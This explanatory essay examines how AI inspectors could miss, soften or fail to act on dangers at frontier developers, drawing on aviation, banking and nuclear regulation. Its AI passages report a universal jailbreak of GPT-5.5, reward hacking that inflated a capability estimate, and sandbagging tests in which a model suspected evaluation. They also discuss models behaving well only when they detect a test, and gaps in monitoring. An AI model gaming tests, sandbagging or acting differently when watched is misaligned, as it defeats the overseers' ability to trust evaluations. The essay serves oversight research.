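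Alternating weeks made a fairly good test, because the same factories built both sets of aircraft. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare the results, so its staff may have been more careful than they will be later. The test also covered a routine check on each finished aircraft, whereas delegation failed on the MAX's design.

A regulator can still sensibly delegate a routine final check to the company so that inspectors can look at earlier stages. The FAA's mistake on the 737 MAX was to delegate the review of a novel system. An AI inspectorate would struggle to delegate only routine checks, because so much of what a frontier developer does is novel.

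### How much inspectors differ

Even inspectors from the same agency don't all notice the same things. The economist Jonathan Feinstein measured this in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), using records of NRC inspections. His problem was that a clean report can mean either a compliant plant or an inspector who missed something. His method, detection-controlled estimation, separates the two:

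P(recorded violation) = P(violation) × P(detection, given a violation)

The model estimates the chance that a plant commits a violation from features of the plant, and the chance that an inspection detects it from features of the inspection, including who carried it out. If one inspector keeps recording fewer violations than colleagues do at similar plants, the model estimates a lower detection rate for that inspector. Feinstein found that detection rates varied considerably between inspectors. The estimates depend on assumptions, including that inspectors rarely record violations that don't exist. The inspections also took place more than 35 years ago.

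Differences in the share of violations that inspectors catch can make the worse of two plants look better. Suppose one inspector catches 80% of violations and another catches 40%. The first would find about five violations at a plant that has six, while the second would find four at a plant that has ten.

An AI regulator with one small team at each developer would have trouble measuring how often its inspectors miss dangers. If the same people always inspect the same company, nobody can tell whether a short list of findings means that the company has few problems or that the team overlooked some.

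### Who would do the inspecting

The obvious sources of government inspectors are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both mainly test models and do research, so inspecting companies would be new to them.

Congress provided up to $10 million for the US Center in the 2026 fiscal year. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The British institute said in 2025 that it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

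Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. The British institute has advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, including a special allowance on top of the ordinary civil-service salary. Leading developers commonly advertise $300,000 or more for research engineers in the United States, plus shares that can be worth more than the salary. Government can offer interesting work and a sense of public purpose, and the British institute has recruited some very good people that way. But someone leaving a developer may have to give up most of their income.

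The US Center has also had trouble appointing a director. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then reportedly reversed its decision while he was joining, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The post reportedly went to Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall may run the Center well, but the reversal could reasonably make other researchers hesitate to leave secure jobs to work there.

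Even skilled staff need time to test a model. The British institute took six hours to find a single attack, called a universal jailbreak, that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

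SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, had even less time to assess OpenAI's Astra. It agreed to five working days and got four, according to NPR. Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often considered necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the time it had.

### No agreed measure of safety

A test score depends on more than the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry, can determine whether a capability appears at all. The budget can have the same effect. In simulated cyberattacks run by the British institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An inspector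 who stopped at 10 million tokens could in good faith have reported that the model was much less dangerous than it was.

How a test is scored can change the result just as much. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a set reliability. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both figures measure what the model can do, not how safe it is, and they give little evidence of what it tends to do or whether the company's controls would stop it.

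Evaluation results also generalise poorly from one setting to another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make them informative about situations the evaluators did not test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that they become less reliable as testers move from one model to groups of interacting agents. An inspector examining a developer's internal use of AI would mostly deal with such groups.

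In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the assumptions that must hold before anyone can conclude from test results that a model is safe. The testers must have thought of all the important threats, chosen tasks that are good proxies for the real dangers, and drawn out everything the model can do. They argue that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well.

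Evaluators don't report their results in a common form either, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* acknowledges. That makes it harder for an inspector at one company to learn from findings at another.

METR and Redwood estimated that up to a quarter of OpenAI's relevant agent traffic was outside its monitoring, but they had no accepted limit to compare that estimate with. Without such a limit, an inspector has little basis for disputing a company's claim that its own figure is normal.

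### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models learn from enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and much of their later training consists of tasks that a program scores. They can therefore learn to recognise signs of an artificial situation, such as a conveniently placed password. If training rewards good behaviour in such situations, a model may learn to behave well only in them, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

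Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. It put the model in a situation where high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. The model may have answered correctly because it is honest, or because it suspected that someone was checking.

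An invented example shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous before the test, *d* the chance that the test catches a dangerous model that doesn't recognise it, and *a* the chance that a dangerous model recognises the test and then behaves perfectly. If safe models always pass, then:

P(dangerous, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *d*(1 − *a*)) / [*p*(1 − *d*(1 − *a*)) + 1 − *p*]

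Suppose that *p* is 10% and *d* is 90%. If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If the model has a 50% chance of recognising the test, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 6%. If it has a 90% chance of recognising the test, the chance of danger stays around 9%, so the inspector learns almost nothing from a pass.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem already is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that evaluators are losing the ability to study how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Mallen told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Both could be right, since today's models might be mostly harmless even as the tests that would reveal a harmful one get weaker.

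A resident inspector could also examine the training run, as Apollo Research recommends, including how the developer responded to warning signs. An early version of the model may misbehave in ways that a later one has learned to hide. But this review takes more skill than running a test, and few people outside the developers have managed a large training run.

### Handing the reading to AI

Inspectors with too much to read will use AI to read it, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI model could also analyse or summarise material too sensitive for a company to share directly.

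The tool will often come from the company under inspection, whose models are among the best available and are already allowed to run on its systems. The British institute used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex.

Neither practice is improper. Many of OpenAI's customers use Codex, so a test that leaves it out may underestimate what those customers can do. The institute's attack also worked, so Codex evidently didn't protect OpenAI.

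Letting a developer's model choose which logs a human reads is riskier. The model may miss the same things as the company's monitors, especially if they are built on the same model. The company might also be able to see the inspector's questions in its usage records. One of the company's models is also a poor choice of assistant if the inspector is there to find out whether those models subvert the controls on them.

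Using an AI tool to review logs is also delegation, but if the tool wrongly passes over a log, there may be nobody who knows about the mistake. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, knew about the problems with MCAS and raised some of them inside the company, so investigators could later reconstruct what had happened.

### What would improve an inspector's judgement

Higher pay is the simplest remedy, though it won't help much if hiring takes a year. US bank regulators already set salaries outside the general federal scale, and Britain has shown that a special allowance can work for AI specialists. A hundred inspectors at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year before overheads, which a levy on the frontier developers could easily cover. The salary wouldn't match the value of a developer's shares, but people who want the job could afford to take it.

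Secondments, in which another organisation lends its staff for a fixed time, are faster. US agencies can already borrow people from universities and some non-profits. Staff borrowed from the developers would have the most current knowledge, but their loyalty would be in doubt. In either case, secondees take their knowledge with them when they leave. Secondments are therefore a good way to start an inspectorate, but it would be a mistake to keep relying on them unless permanent staff work beside the secondees and learn from them.

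The same number of experts would probably achieve more in pooled teams. One or two generalists would stay at each company, while specialists in training, security and interpretability moved between companies. The NRC does something similar with its resident inspectors and regional specialists. Brundage and colleagues propose consortia and subcontracting for private auditors that lack some of the necessary skills.

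A specialist who has examined monitoring at four developers knows what good monitoring looks like, which partly makes up for the lack of an agreed scale. But if specialists visit only on request, the generalist has to recognise when to call for help, so it would be better for specialists to visit on a schedule as well.

A small inspectorate could do more if the burden of proof were on the developer. The developer would have to explain why it believes a system is safe and defend each assumption, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend. The inspector would then only need to find the weakest step in the argument, which takes less work than building one. If the developer couldn't defend an assumption, the regulator would treat the safety claim as unproven.

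A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, and preparing one can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had not checked their work properly.

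A written case therefore needs a reader with the skill and freedom to challenge it. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be able to choose their own measures, not only confirm the company's, and that every audit should state its level of assurance. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues accept that nobody can reach that level yet. Publishing the level would at least keep a brief review from being mistaken for a thorough one.

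The inspectorate should also control its own analysis tools. It could run a model from a different developer, or one whose weights are public, on secure machines at the site. A model weaker than the company's own might miss more misconduct, so inspectors need to measure how much it misses. They can plant known examples of misconduct in the logs and count how many the model finds.

They can also have two reviewers, human or AI, read the same records independently. If one finds *n*₁ serious events, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is:

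*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one person finds 12 events, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The estimated total is 20, and together they have found 16 different events, so about four are still missing. Two people could use the same check to learn how much inspectors at a single company differ, which would otherwise be hard to discover.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. Two tools built on the same model will tend to find and miss the same events. If each finds 10 events and 9 of them are the same, the formula gives a total of about 11, even when the true number is 20. Using two copies of the developer's own model could therefore make a search that missed many events look nearly complete.

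### The chance that it happens again

Inspectors will almost certainly rely on the developer's specialists and tests for part of their work, because evaluators already do and have no quick alternative. The gradual loss of skill that weakened the FAA is less of a concern at first, since a new AI inspectorate would have little skill to lose. It would start roughly where the FAA was with the 737 MAX, with a small staff overseeing a much larger and better-informed company.

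No embedded assessor at an AI company is publicly known to have had evidence of a serious danger and failed to understand it. Such a failure is still more likely than not within the first five years of any resident programme, and the public may never hear about it if it causes no harm. JPMorgan's examiners overlooked warning signs in a kind of risk that banks had measured for decades. AI inspectors would have to judge newer risks with worse measures, and some of the systems they examine may behave differently when they detect a test.

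Within a year or two, pooled specialists and independent tools could reduce the risk of inspectors missing a danger, even without an agreed measure of safety. If governments instead send one or two generalists to each developer and let the company's models sort the logs, the inspectors will probably miss most of the dangers that the company itself has missed.

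## Whether the inspector will report it

An inspector who finds and understands a danger may still leave it out of the report, or describe it so mildly that nobody worries. The inspector may hope for a job at the company or own shares in it. Inspectors may also come to see the matter as the company does, which is called cultural capture. Or they may want to keep the company cooperating because their later work depends on it.

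All of these lead to a lenient report, so outsiders easily confuse them. But they should leave different evidence, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

| Cause of silence | What the inspector privately thinks | Where the softening should be strongest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material interest | The finding is serious, but reporting it would cost me | Among people who own shares or are close to a job move | Share bans, cooling-off periods |
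| Cultural capture | The finding is minor | Among people who have been on site longest, including those who never plan to leave | Reviewers from elsewhere, newcomers |
| Keeping cooperation | The finding is serious, but better handled quietly | Just before the company decides whether to renew access | A legal right of access, publication terms fixed in advance |

An inspector who is protecting a relationship with the company will write a milder report than their notes support. An inspector who has been culturally captured will write mild notes too, because they have come to see problems the way the company does. A rule requiring honesty won't help in that case, since the inspector already reports what they believe.

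### Capture without a bribe

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes three ways an industry can shape its regulators' views without paying them. People more readily accept opinions from those they regard as part of their own group, those with high status, and those in their social circle. James Kwak, a law professor, draws on experiments with strangers. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another, people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random.

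He also describes a 2010 visit to a bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's main regulator, which kept a team on site.

The experiments show that people do small favours for their own side, but not that a trained examiner would overlook a danger. Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a particular outcome, and he conceded the point to his critics again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). An inspector who adopts the company's view may instead have learned that the company was right. A regulator could check by giving the same evidence to a long-serving inspector and a newcomer. If the long-serving inspector is regularly more lenient and later events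 support the newcomer, capture is the better explanation.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to find out why the bank had not seen the financial crisis coming. Beim, a finance professor and former investment banker, worked with eight of the bank's senior vice presidents. According to ProPublica, his confidential report described examiners who feared contradicting their bosses and managers who weakened findings to reach consensus. One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

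Beim (2014), in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, told a Senate subcommittee that he had found a great deal of what he called the weak form of capture at the New York Fed, in which a regulator is too timid to enforce its rules strictly. He had found no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. He blamed the timidity in particular on able mid-career regulators all hoping for a job at a company they regulate, and on regulators needing banks to explain what their data mean, since a confrontational examiner gets only the facts without the explanation.

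Beim had seen that dependence as a banker. Around 1980, when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed asked him to explain swaps, then a new kind of derivative. After several hours, its officials still had only an elementary grasp of them.

His claim about jobs is an opinion, and "all" is surely too strong. The need for cooperation has better support, because an examiner recorded her colleagues talking about it.

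Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts, even if some proved disruptive. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her the following May. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

In January 2012 her team looked at a deal in which Goldman took a fee to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, making Santander's capital look stronger. The team's leader, Michael Silva, who had been one of Beim's eight, thought the deal "legal but shady" and told his staff to look for something worse. One clause seemed to require the Fed's agreement. When a Goldman executive told the examiners the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, they moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals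 in future.

That worry was reasonable. A bank has to answer an examiner's questions, but it has more freedom over what it volunteers. The downside was that Goldman learned it could expect a mild reaction. ProPublica could not establish whether the team ever sent even the letter of concern it had discussed.

Segarra's task was to judge whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it had no policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Examiners who did the same job at other banks agreed, according to Segarra and one other person who was there. Silva pointed to a passage on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct, and he and his deputy pressed her to change her conclusion. She offered to submit her original conclusion and let her superiors overrule her. About a week later Silva fired her, saying that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability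 not to substitute her judgement for everyone else's.

The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra only for her performance and rejected her allegations about its integrity. Goldman said she had been plainly wrong about the policy, but two compliance experts ProPublica consulted thought the code of conduct fell short of the guidance. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and on the recordings she sometimes cuts people off, but a former colleague called her "a breath of fresh air".

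Segarra sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2014 without deciding who was right about Goldman. The whistleblower law she relied on mainly protects people who report possible violations of a law or regulation, but she had accused Goldman of falling short of a Federal Reserve guideline, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015) and held that the law did not apply to her three superiors.

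Segarra, the toughest examiner on the team, had also interviewed for jobs at Goldman, three times by the bank's count and four by her own. Her case is some evidence against the theory that examiners go soft on a bank because they hope to work there, but one case can't settle much. A critic could also suspect that she was tough because she held a grudge.

### Southwest Airlines

In March 2007 Southwest told the FAA that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s, which had made nearly 60,000 flights while overdue. Under a voluntary disclosure programme, an airline could avoid a fine by reporting its own violation, provided the violation had stopped. But Southwest kept flying the 46 aircraft, which made about 1,450 more flights over the next nine days with the consent of Douglas Gawadzinski, the FAA supervisor in charge of the airline's maintenance. Southwest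 found cracks in six of the aircraft.

Two inspectors in his office, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress, testifying before the House transportation committee in April 2008. Boutris said he had tried for years to make his supervisor act on the airline's poor records. The FAA had taken him off oversight of Southwest for months because of a complaint against him. Peters, close to tears, said a manager had looked at a family photograph in his office and warned him not to endanger his career.

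The Transportation Department's inspector general, Calvin Scovel, concluded that the FAA office had become too collaborative with Southwest. The airline's manager who dealt with the FAA was a former inspector from that office. The FAA had also been encouraging its staff to treat airlines as customers, and its disclosure programme worked only if airlines kept volunteering their mistakes. Friendship, outlook and the wish for cooperation were all reasons for leniency, so nobody can say which was decisive. Investigators did not show that anyone had promised Gawadzinski anything. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

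Segarra, Boutris and Peters reported what they found, but their managers blocked the findings or failed to act on them. An inspectorate that worries only about the honesty of its on-site inspectors will miss this problem, because the person who manages the relationship with the company is often under the most pressure to keep it friendly.

### What studies of job moves show

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tested whether US bank regulators trade leniency for jobs by tracing their careers through published CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense than when it was light, the opposite of what we would expect if favours bought jobs.

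The three economists think this fits "regulatory schooling" better than a trade in favours. On this account, banks in trouble with their regulator will pay for people who know its rules, so strict enforcement makes its employees' skills more valuable. One drawback of schooling is that it gives those employees a reason to like complicated rules. The study measures staff movements across whole states, so it can't rule out a quiet bargain between one examiner and one bank.

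Research on individual decisions is less reassuring. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other likely employers. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later took private jobs mostly enforced more aggressively, though some who joined firms that defend the accused did not.

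Much of the difference probably comes from what the future employer wants, since a patent applicant wants approval and a law firm wants someone who has won difficult cases.

AI developers hire evaluators for their skill at finding flaws, so a clever discovery about a monitoring system improves an inspector's job prospects. The hope of being hired should therefore rarely stop an inspector from reporting technical findings. It may much more often stop them from reporting that executives ignored a warning or broke a public promise, because developers don't hire people for making such reports.

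The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a bank regulator's defences against capture in *OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* (2019). The regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, was one of those overseeing JPMorgan during the London Whale trades. The GAO found policies that encouraged openness about decisions, but also gaps in how the agency documented its supervisory work and used information about conflicts of interest. It did not show that banks had captured anyone. But when records are missing, nobody can later tell whether an examiner changed a conclusion for a good reason. An auditor could review an AI inspectorate in the same way from its first year, without having to prove capture.

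### A field where everyone knows each other

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen said the industry gains influence through agenda-setting, ten through influence over academics, nine through managing information, and seven through cultural capture through status. The interviews were about how rules are made rather than inspection, and the experts' beliefs don't show how often capture occurs. The influence over academics still matters here because inspectors would come from the same small research community.

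That community is very small. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a much-discussed July 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning. Both later moved to OpenAI and say it fired them over their contact with outside evaluators. If they are right, the revolving door had brought an evaluator's habits into the company rather than the reverse.

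Shared beliefs may be a bigger problem than shared employers. Kwak suggests that the US Environmental Protection Agency resists capture partly because people who join it already want to protect the environment from industry. Many AI evaluators are similarly motivated by a fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, but many of the developers' employees, especially Anthropic's safety staff, share that fear. An evaluator who would distrust an oil executive may trust a friend who left academia to make AI safe and works down the corridor. Because such trust is often deserved, evaluators will find it hard to notice the cases where it is misplaced.

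A more ordinary conflict of interest is financial. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some assessors will come from AI companies and own shares they can't sell for some time. They could be inspecting a company in which they hold most of their savings. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff also risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company, as Vox revealed. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares, but an inspectorate should still ask recruits from every developer what they have signed.

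The wish to be invited back already influences evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and she was arguing for her own legislation. METR provided better evidence when it admitted that the same concern partly shaped its risk report.

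A public inspector with a right of entry would have less reason to fear losing access. The Goldman recordings suggest that such an inspector would still want to stay on good terms with the company. The New York Fed could demand any information it wanted from Goldman, yet its staff worked to keep the bank forthcoming. An AI inspector would depend even more on the company's explanations, because AI is newer than banking and changes faster.

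### An inspector who dislikes the company

An inspector can also be biased toward exaggerating problems. They may believe that nobody should build frontier AI, have left the company on bad terms, or want the fame of a dramatic discovery. Such a person might report an ordinary software fault as evidence of a scheming model.

A whole regulator can become too severe, especially after a scandal. Days after the Southwest hearing, American Airlines grounded its MD-80 aircraft and cancelled more than 3,000 flights because FAA inspectors had found fault with how it had secured some bundles of wires. The wiring rule had a safety purpose, but many people in the industry thought the FAA was making up for its earlier laxity.

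False alarms waste a developer's time and damage the inspectorate. After two or three, the company's managers will discount the next report, and its engineers will stop explaining things informally. Segarra's case shows why this is difficult to deal with. Her managers' complaints about her manner may have been fair, but they could equally have been a convenient way to avoid her finding. A regulator should therefore settle whether the finding is correct before considering whether the inspector is difficult to work with.

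An inspector's bias against the company is probably easier to correct than bias in its favor. The company has the staff and the motive to rebut an unfair report, but nobody outside knows enough to object to one that is too favorable. This is a reason to publish the company's written reply beside the finding, without letting the company edit the finding.

### Jobs and shares

The one-year cooling-off period for US bank examiners applies only to banks they examined. According to Beim, it covers people who served as the senior examiner for at least two months of their last year. An examiner who changes duties more than ten months before leaving can avoid it. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended its version to deputies and other senior members of its teams. After the Southwest affair, the FAA introduced a two-year limit on former inspectors representing an airline they oversaw.

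Beim wants a three-year ban on working anywhere in the regulated industry. In his own example, Silva left for GE Capital in 2013, which a ban limited to the bank he had supervised would not have prevented.

A three-year ban would be too long for AI. A researcher who spent that long away from frontier models would return with badly outdated skills, so the best candidates would refuse the post. For the same reason, even a one-year ban is a heavier burden in AI than in banking. A better rule would ban every member of an inspection team, junior or senior, from working for the inspected developer for one year after they leave, and would pay their salaries during that year. If ten inspectors earning $400,000 left each year, this would cost $4 million a year.

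The ban would still let inspectors take jobs at rival developers. That weakens it if leniency towards likely employers in general is as common among inspectors as it was among patent examiners. But barring inspectors from the whole industry would leave these specialists with very few places to work. The regulator could instead require them to declare any job talks at once and stop working on inspections of the company involved.

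A cooling-off period does not prevent friendships between inspectors and former colleagues who now work for the company. In 2015 Goldman agreed to pay $50 million to New York's bank regulator after an employee who used to work at the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there.

Banning inspectors from owning shares in AI developers is simpler and has good precedents. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff cannot own shares in nuclear companies on a prohibited list, and federal officials who must sell investments to comply with ethics rules can often defer the capital gains tax. If an inspector's shares in a private developer have no ready buyer, the developer could be required to buy them back at a recent valuation, or the inspector could not inspect that company until the shares can be sold.

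Banning assessors from owning a developer's shares removes only part of the conflict of interest, because they may also hope to work there. Suppose an assessor owns $1 million of the shares and a damaging report would lower their value by 2%. He would lose $20,000. If the report also reduced his chance of a job at the developer by 20 percentage points, and the job paid $300,000 a year more than his present one, he would lose an expected $60,000 for each year he might have held it. With $10 million in shares, he would lose $200,000 on them. These figures are invented, but for people with modest holdings the prospect of a job is likely to matter more than the shares, and it is harder to regulate.

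### Making disagreement visible

Rules about jobs and shares don't help when an inspector sincerely believes the company is right, or when the inspector's manager suppresses the finding. To address these cases, the inspectorate needs to change how it writes and approves reports.

Peer review helps if the reviewers come from outside the resident team. The examiners assigned to other banks who agreed with Segarra did not depend on Goldman's goodwill, and several had similar trouble with the resident teams at their own banks. But nobody had to act on their opinion. Reviewers should be able to put their opinion in the file, and a manager who overrides it should have to give a reason. In AI, reviewers would ideally have no close ties to the company's safety staff, which may mean bringing in people from nuclear safety or computer security who know less about models.

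Peter Wills's proposal for supervising AI developers includes appointing a devil's advocate. Experiments by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) suggest this is a weak measure, because groups thought more creatively when one member really disagreed than when someone only played the part. Beim's preference for hiring people who are willing to disagree is sounder, but the New York Fed then rated one such hire on her ability to get along with colleagues. If an inspectorate wants dissenters, managers who work with the company every day should not decide whether those dissenters keep their jobs.

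An NRC employee who objects to a decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel must review, and can appeal the result. Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one in 2013. He argued that the reactors should stop running until their owner had shown that they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel and, on appeal, the agency rejected his argument. But he stayed at the NRC, and outsiders could later read and judge his reasoning.

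Segarra asked for this remedy when she offered to file her conclusion and be overruled. It takes little effort, and it counters every cause of silence to some degree. An inspector who hopes for a job at the company can't easily be sure that a colleague won't file what he leaves out. A manager who wants to protect the relationship with the company has to overrule an inspector in writing. If the inspector who files the objection is the biased one, others can see that from the record too.

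To make the right useful, inspectors should enter each concern in a log that the company can't see before they discuss it with anyone there. Someone who works off-site and has no relationship with the staff to protect should then decide what goes into the report. The resident can stay on friendly terms with the staff, and the difference between the log and the report shows how much the inspectorate has softened.

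Legal protection should cover more than reports of broken laws, because so few binding rules yet apply to AI safety. A law modelled on the one that did not protect Segarra would not cover most disputes about whether a developer had followed guidance or its own safety policy. It would probably cover reports of an immediate danger to the public, but by then the report may come too late. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting attempted interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. The channel should also accept complaints about the assessor's own employer.

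### Which silence to expect

By METR's own account, AI evaluators have already softened what they report to preserve their access, and this will continue for as long as developers decide who comes back. Most of the softening will affect tone and emphasis, but the danger is that it will also affect the few findings a company would most like to keep private.

There is also perhaps a two-in-three chance during the first ten years of continuous inspection that an inspector or assessor will publicly accuse their own organisation of burying a finding. Banking, aviation and nuclear power have each had such a dispute. AI inspectors would face less settled questions, so managers would have more room to call an unwelcome conclusion premature.

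Proof that an inspector traded a favourable report for a job will be much rarer, partly because the two sides can reach such a bargain without ever stating it. Cultural capture is the hardest to predict, since no inspector has yet worked inside an AI developer for long enough to show how it happens. The six METR staff who started at Anthropic in October 2026 may be the first to stay that long. After a year, METR could check for it by asking a colleague who has never worked at Anthropic to read the same evidence and write a separate report.

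## Whether anyone acts on the report

Even an honest report needs someone with power over the company to act on it. In older industries, inspectors often recorded problems while the firm carried on as before. One inspector at Southwest Airlines tried for years to get his supervisor to act on the airline's poor records.

An agency may fail to act on an inspector's report because it lacks the legal power to stop a firm, or because it demands more proof than an inspector can supply. Its senior officials may worry too much about what a stoppage would cost the firm. Its procedures may be too slow to avert the danger, or politicians may overrule it. Giving a regulator more legal power won't help if its officials are unwilling to use the power they have.

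### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. Its reactor vessel holds water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure under a heavy steel lid. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid so that the control rods can move. The water contains boric acid, which does little to stainless steel but corrodes the carbon steel of the lid.

In early 2001 a South Carolina plant found cracks running around some of its nozzles. Pressure could force a nozzle cracked in this way out of the lid and drain the cooling water. That August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31. The request was a bulletin, which an NRC official later stressed was not a regulatory requirement, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). By late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not inspected theirs.

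NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of 2001. Every other plant of its type had already found cracks, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, replied that the reactor could safely run until its planned refuelling at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and accepted a shutdown date of February 16, 2002, about halfway between the two. FirstEnergy also agreed to extra precautions, such as running the reactor slightly cooler.

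FirstEnergy had misled the agency about its earlier inspections. Hardened boric acid had covered part of the lid, but the company overstated how much its staff could see and said they had found no leaking nozzles. In 2006 the company admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, and agreed to pay $28 million. Juries later convicted two of its engineers and acquitted a consultant.

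The NRC's resident inspectors had seen some of the evidence. During the refuelling in 2000, someone showed a resident inspector a picture of the rust and boric acid on the lid, which GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reproduces. The residents also knew that filters in the plant's radiation monitors kept clogging with rust and boric acid, but they did not realise that the lid was corroding.

NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* dates the start of the shutdown to February 16. On March 7 FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid, according to GAO. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the water. By March 13 the NRC had told FirstEnergy it would need approval to restart, as an NRC letter (2002) shows. The plant stayed shut for two years.

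The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about FirstEnergy's finances, as ENR reported. He also found that they had set too high a burden of proof. The NRC can shut a plant when it lacks reasonable assurance that the plant is safe, but he thought staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger.

The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), replied on behalf of all the commissioners that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC argued that FirstEnergy's information and the staff's analysis had justified a short delay, and that the nozzle cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted.

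Meserve had a point about the cracks. Nobody had expected a hole in the lid, and the corrosion had been going on for years, so an inspection in December would have found it only weeks sooner. But his defence relied partly on information from a company that had misled the agency.

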